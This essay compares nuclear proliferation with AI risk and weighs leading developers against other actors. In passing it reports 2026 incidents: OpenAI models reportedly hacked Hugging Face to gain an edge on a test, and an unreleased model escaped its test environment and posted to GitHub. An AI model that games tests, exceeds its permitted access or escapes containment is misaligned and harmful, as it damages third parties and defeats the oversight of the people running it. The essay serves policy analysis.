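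The thefts are more clearly linked to catastrophic risk through the money they raise. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in the FBI's Cyber Division quoted by Greig, says North Korea uses such thefts to pay for weapons of mass destruction. Binance says about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets have been frozen, which leaves more than $3 billion unfrozen.

### Spread as a danger of its own

Some strategists accept that rivalry between the leading powers is dangerous but treat the spread of AI as a separate problem. The best-known example is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Hatz summarises the strategy in three parts. The first adapts nuclear deterrence to AI rivals, so that a state that tried to dominate the world with AI would risk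 attacks on its data centres. The second would use AI to make the United States more competitive. The third, nonproliferation, aims to keep dangerous AI away from hostile actors by controlling chips, protecting model weights and preventing misuse.

The case for treating terrorists separately is that they are hard to deter, so the only reliable protection is to keep dangerous models out of their hands. This is urgent because open-weight models are only a short time behind the leading models, and Semafor points out that users can remove the guardrails from open-weight models.

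The nuclear record gives this view more support than it first seems to. New nuclear states may have caused few expected deaths partly because governments worked hard to limit the number of such states. In the worked example, the three pairs that don't directly involve two major powers contribute 2 to 6 percent of expected deaths, or up to 2 percent each. It would take roughly 50 to 150 such pairs to match the major powers. That many nuclear rivalries were never likely, but thousands of groups could download the same AI model. If each added even a small risk of catastrophe, the total could exceed the risk from the leading firms.

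The leaders would still have to do much of the work of preventing spread, since the best model weights can only be stolen from a leading firm. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, notes that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He expects that rival AI teams would stay close behind even with security that strict.

Limits on open-weight models would also need China's agreement, because Chinese companies make the best ones. Boudreaux and colleagues, also covered in Hatz's review, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

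## Where the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fails

The argument from nuclear history assumes that what made large arsenals dangerous would also make leading AI developers dangerous. Critics reply that the two technologies are too different for one to guide thinking about the other. Hatz thinks this overlooks how scholars mostly use the comparison. Many of the 43 works in the review don't depend on a close match between nuclear weapons and AI. They use concepts such as deterrence to describe how AI rivals might behave, or examine why certain policies failed.

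In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. A plan for AI that preserved one country's lead would probably meet the same objection, whether or not computer chips resemble uranium.

Michael Horowitz, whose 2009 study found that new nuclear states go through a risky early period, is more sceptical of the comparison. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses. They argue that it has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold enriched uranium and plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced ones to China despite export controls. The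 two technologies also differ in how they add to a country's power, since even one crude bomb transforms its position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

Hatz disagrees with Horowitz and Kahn less than it seems. Horowitz and Kahn mainly object to copying the non-proliferation system, and Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even when it shows that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. None of them tries to settle whether the leading developers or everyone else will cause more of the harm.

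Critics of the comparison can also exaggerate the differences. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, write that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use and that AI has none. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, objects that governments had to negotiate those lines, and that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where to draw them. The long dispute over Iran's uranium enrichment supports Röhrlich's view.

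### How much one case can prove

An analogy can suggest how a danger might arise, but not how large it will be in the new case. Hatz notes that nuclear history happened only once and nobody can rerun it to see what would have happened otherwise.

The method that Barrett and colleagues used for false alarms shows roughly how much a single case should count as evidence. If the leading owners accounted for most of the expected harm in *s* out of *n* dangerous technologies, the average estimate of how often this happens is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The estimate is one half before any cases are counted and two thirds after the nuclear case. One technology with the opposite record would bring it back to one half. Even two thirds is too high if AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect who causes the harm.

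*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 position paper, justifies the nuclear comparison partly on the grounds that AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. Shared intuitions make the comparison easy to explain but are not evidence that it is right.

### Model weights can be copied

Someone who downloads an AI model's weights has a finished model, but A. Q. Khan's customers still had to make their own bomb material. Libya bought centrifuge equipment from the mid-1990s until 2003 and never got a working enrichment plant.

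Klyman and Piliero argue that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop its spread. Firms that keep their weights private still have to prevent theft. The United States and China have both spied extensively on each other's AI work, according to an essay by Iskander Rehman for West Point's Modern War Institute.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with its own copy of a Chinese model, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). An attacker could download a model just as easily, so more of the risk from AI comes from actors other than the leaders than is the case with nuclear weapons.

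The Hugging Face breach is also the best argument for open models. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called afterwards for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A copied model also needs chips, so a small group with free weights could run a few copies, but not the many thousands that a leading firm can. Copying therefore matters most for attacks that need little computing power.

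### One attack might not need a large owner

The size of North Korea's arsenal limits how many people it could kill, but an AI-assisted attack may have no such limit. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that the harm from AI comes when people misuse released models, for example to develop biological weapons or attack infrastructure. If one model can give enough help with such attacks, a small group with that model could be as dangerous as a large firm.

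The Hugging Face breach involved two models that OpenAI needed great resources to build, but a much smaller organization that had the same models could probably have carried it out. The breach killed nobody, however, and no small group has yet used AI to cause a catastrophe.

A large owner of computing power still has an advantage when each attack is likely to fail, because it can make more attempts. If each independent attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 0.1 percent, 1,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. When *p* is 10 percent, 50 attempts are almost certain to include a success, and more computing power adds little. The large owner's advantage therefore shrinks as models improve and *p* rises.

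Horowitz and Kahn also question whether AI would enable unskilled people to build weapons of mass destruction. Such weapons take physical work as well as knowledge, and Libya struggled with that work even with expert help. If they are right, this difference is much smaller than it looks, at least for biological and nuclear weapons.

Gibbons compares the heads of the leading AI firms with an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. A president's order would kill people directly, while a released model does this kind of harm only when someone else misuses it. This difference shifts risk from the firms towards others only if the person who misuses the model bears the responsibility. But one could attribute part of the harm to the firm that released the model, just as China and the Soviet Union would share responsibility for a war fought with Pakistan's bombs.

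### Harm without an enemy

A nuclear weapon that went off by accident could destroy a city, but it would probably lead to a catastrophe only if an enemy responded. In the 2024 survey of nuclear risk, assuming an accidental detonation did not change the median forecast of a catastrophe. An AI system that escaped from a test might go on doing damage with no enemy involved. Rehman sees no nuclear equivalent to the alignment problem, the task of keeping a very capable AI system's aims compatible with those of the people in charge of it.

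TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to get information that would help them do well on a test. The day before disclosing this, OpenAI described another case, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Both cases happened at a leading firm, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was also unreleased.

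This difference moves risk towards the leading AI companies, because they have the most capable models first. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* similarly said that what happens inside these companies now affects everyone outside them.

The lead is short, though. Developers a few months behind will soon be testing models of the same ability, and some may take less care. If five of them each ran a third of the leader's risk, together they would add more risk than the leader did. They could learn from the leader's mistakes, as Anthropic did when OpenAI's disclosure led it to check its own tests, but only if the leader notices those mistakes and publishes them.

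### Private firms lead

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and still own all nuclear weapons today. But in 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable where participants stressed that the American government is not the main builder of advanced AI. They concluded that the government cannot rely on secrecy or direct control to manage the danger.

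Private leadership in AI increases the risk both from others and from the leaders themselves. Companies make money by selling access to their models, so many customers can use them, and some may misuse them. Rehman also thinks that company networks are more exposed to spies than secure government sites. The risk from the leaders increases because companies compete to release models first, which gives them a reason to cut testing short.

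In February 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department argued over safeguards on the company's AI. The federation's report cites the dispute as an example of what can happen when a government and a developer disagree. A government weapons laboratory would have had much less freedom to resist.

But private companies may not keep leading AI development through a serious crisis. Rehman points out that Lincoln nationalised the telegraph network during the American Civil War, and thinks the United States could use a 1950 law to make AI companies support its military in a war with China. The leading firms would then look more like nuclear weapons programmes. Nuclear weapons development was also never purely governmental, since European companies sold Pakistan much of the equipment for its enrichment plant.

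### Capability is hard to observe

American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Despite this evidence, some senior American officials refused to believe the Soviet Union had the bomb. An AI breakthrough would leave no radioactive trace, and Rehman expects people might take some time to recognise one.

Rehman's recent example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose efficient models surprised American observers in early 2025. A government may rush its own programme if it overestimates a rival, or take risks it would otherwise avoid if it underestimates one. Both mistakes are most dangerous between the leading powers, so this difference between nuclear weapons and AI increases their share of the risk.

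Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI might let one power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. A government that could not tell whether its rival had reached that point would face the same pressure to fire early that North Korea faces, and this could lead to nuclear war. The AI and nuclear dangers would then be one risk, coming mostly from the states with the largest arsenals.

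Daley (2026), however, points out in *Proving the Negative* that AI data centres and their power supplies are easy to see, and that an agreement could require data centres to produce records of how their chips were used. Baker argues in a 2023 study, included in Hatz's review, that focusing on chips could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons.

But computing power is only a rough guide to capability, as DeepSeek's efficiency showed. Daley adds that each check gives the other side a chance to learn secrets. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspections. Panda (2026) concludes in *Trust, but P(verify)* that good verification requires governments to avoid worst-case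 thinking. That will be hard if they fear a rival's lead could become permanent.

### Attackers can hide

A missile's track shows where it came from, so a government knows whom to retaliate against. A cyberattack may come through computers in several countries, which can hide its source. Punishment deters a calculating attacker only if the harm it would do to the attacker, multiplied by the chance that investigators identify the attacker, is greater than the gain from the attack. The harm has to be only slightly greater than the gain if that chance is 97 percent, but more than ten times the gain if it is 10 percent.

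Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous attack. OpenAI revealed only days later that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). During a military crisis, a government that had detected such an attack but did not yet know its source might have blamed its opponent.

This difference mostly shifts the source of risk from superpowers to other actors. A superpower has cities and forces that an enemy can threaten, and it will be an early suspect. A small group may have nothing to threaten and be one of thousands of suspects. But governments can use such groups to conceal their own involvement, so the leading states remain under some suspicion.

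Investigators may be better at identifying attackers than this suggests. Within weeks of the theft from Binance in October 2026, the FBI blamed a North Korean group. North Korea is already under heavy sanctions, so finding a further punishment that would matter to it may be harder than identifying it. Identification would not have deterred the Hugging Face breach either, because no person had decided to attack the company.

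### Frontier abilities become cheap

More than 80 years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a new programme still needs an expensive industrial plant. AI abilities spread much faster. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download.

The comparison fails partly because later developers can match an existing AI model at lower cost. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that American companies think foreign competitors are using this method against them. Direct attempts may be fairly easy to block, but a competitor can also buy records of other people's conversations with the model. Better algorithms also cut costs. If, for illustration,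 the cost of a given ability fell tenfold each year, a model that cost $100 million to build would cost $100,000 three years later.

As a dangerous AI ability spreads, more of the risk comes from actors other than the leaders. Suppose that only the leaders have the ability for six months, that good defences against it take another three years, and that the leaders have learned to handle it safely by the time it spreads. Everyone else then has the ability without good defences in place for six times as long as the leaders had it alone, so they will contribute more risk in total if their combined yearly risk is more than a sixth of what the leaders' was.

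Faster defences would shorten those three years. According to Axios, OpenAI argues that models with strong hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. If so, an old model might be of little use for attacking a company that has a new one. This argument is more convincing for software, which engineers can often repair quickly, than for biological weapons, because vaccines take much longer to make and distribute.

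### Which way the differences point

| Difference from nuclear weapons | Moves risk towards | What would weaken this effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights can be copied | Others | Serious attacks need many copies, and so many chips |
| One attack might not depend on its owner's size | Others | Attacks need many attempts or difficult physical work |
| AI could do harm during building or testing | Leaders | Followers build equally capable models with less care |
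| Private firms lead | Both | Governments take control of the firms |
| Capability is hard to observe | Leaders | Rivals agree to monitor chips and data centres |
| Attackers are hard to identify | Others | Investigators find attackers, and governments can punish them |
| Frontier abilities become cheap | Others, after a delay | Defences improve faster than abilities spread |

Four of the seven differences move risk mainly towards others, but how much they matter depends largely on one shared assumption, that a small group could cause a catastrophe with a very capable model. If it could, the four differences reinforce each other, because more groups would have the means to attack, at lower cost and with less fear of punishment.

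The major powers' share of expected deaths depends more on the size of nuclear arsenals than any other finding does, so it carries over least to AI. Warhead numbers limit the harm a small nuclear state can do, but nobody yet knows whether anything similar limits the harm from a small owner of AI.

Sagan's lesson about organisations applies better to AI. In an essay for the roundtable, Ankit Panda argues that misperception, poor communication and organisational failings caused some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age. All three can occur in an AI company, and the test incidents of 2026 suggest that some already have.

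Rivalry between the leaders also remains a danger, perhaps a greater one. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting the other as an equal that could destroy it. A country that expected to gain a lasting monopoly on the most powerful AI would have less reason to accept limits.

AI does not share the slow pace of nuclear proliferation, which gave governments about 16 years to close Khan's network. Governments may have only a few months to stop a dangerous AI capability from spreading, and they cannot recall a model's weights once someone has published them.
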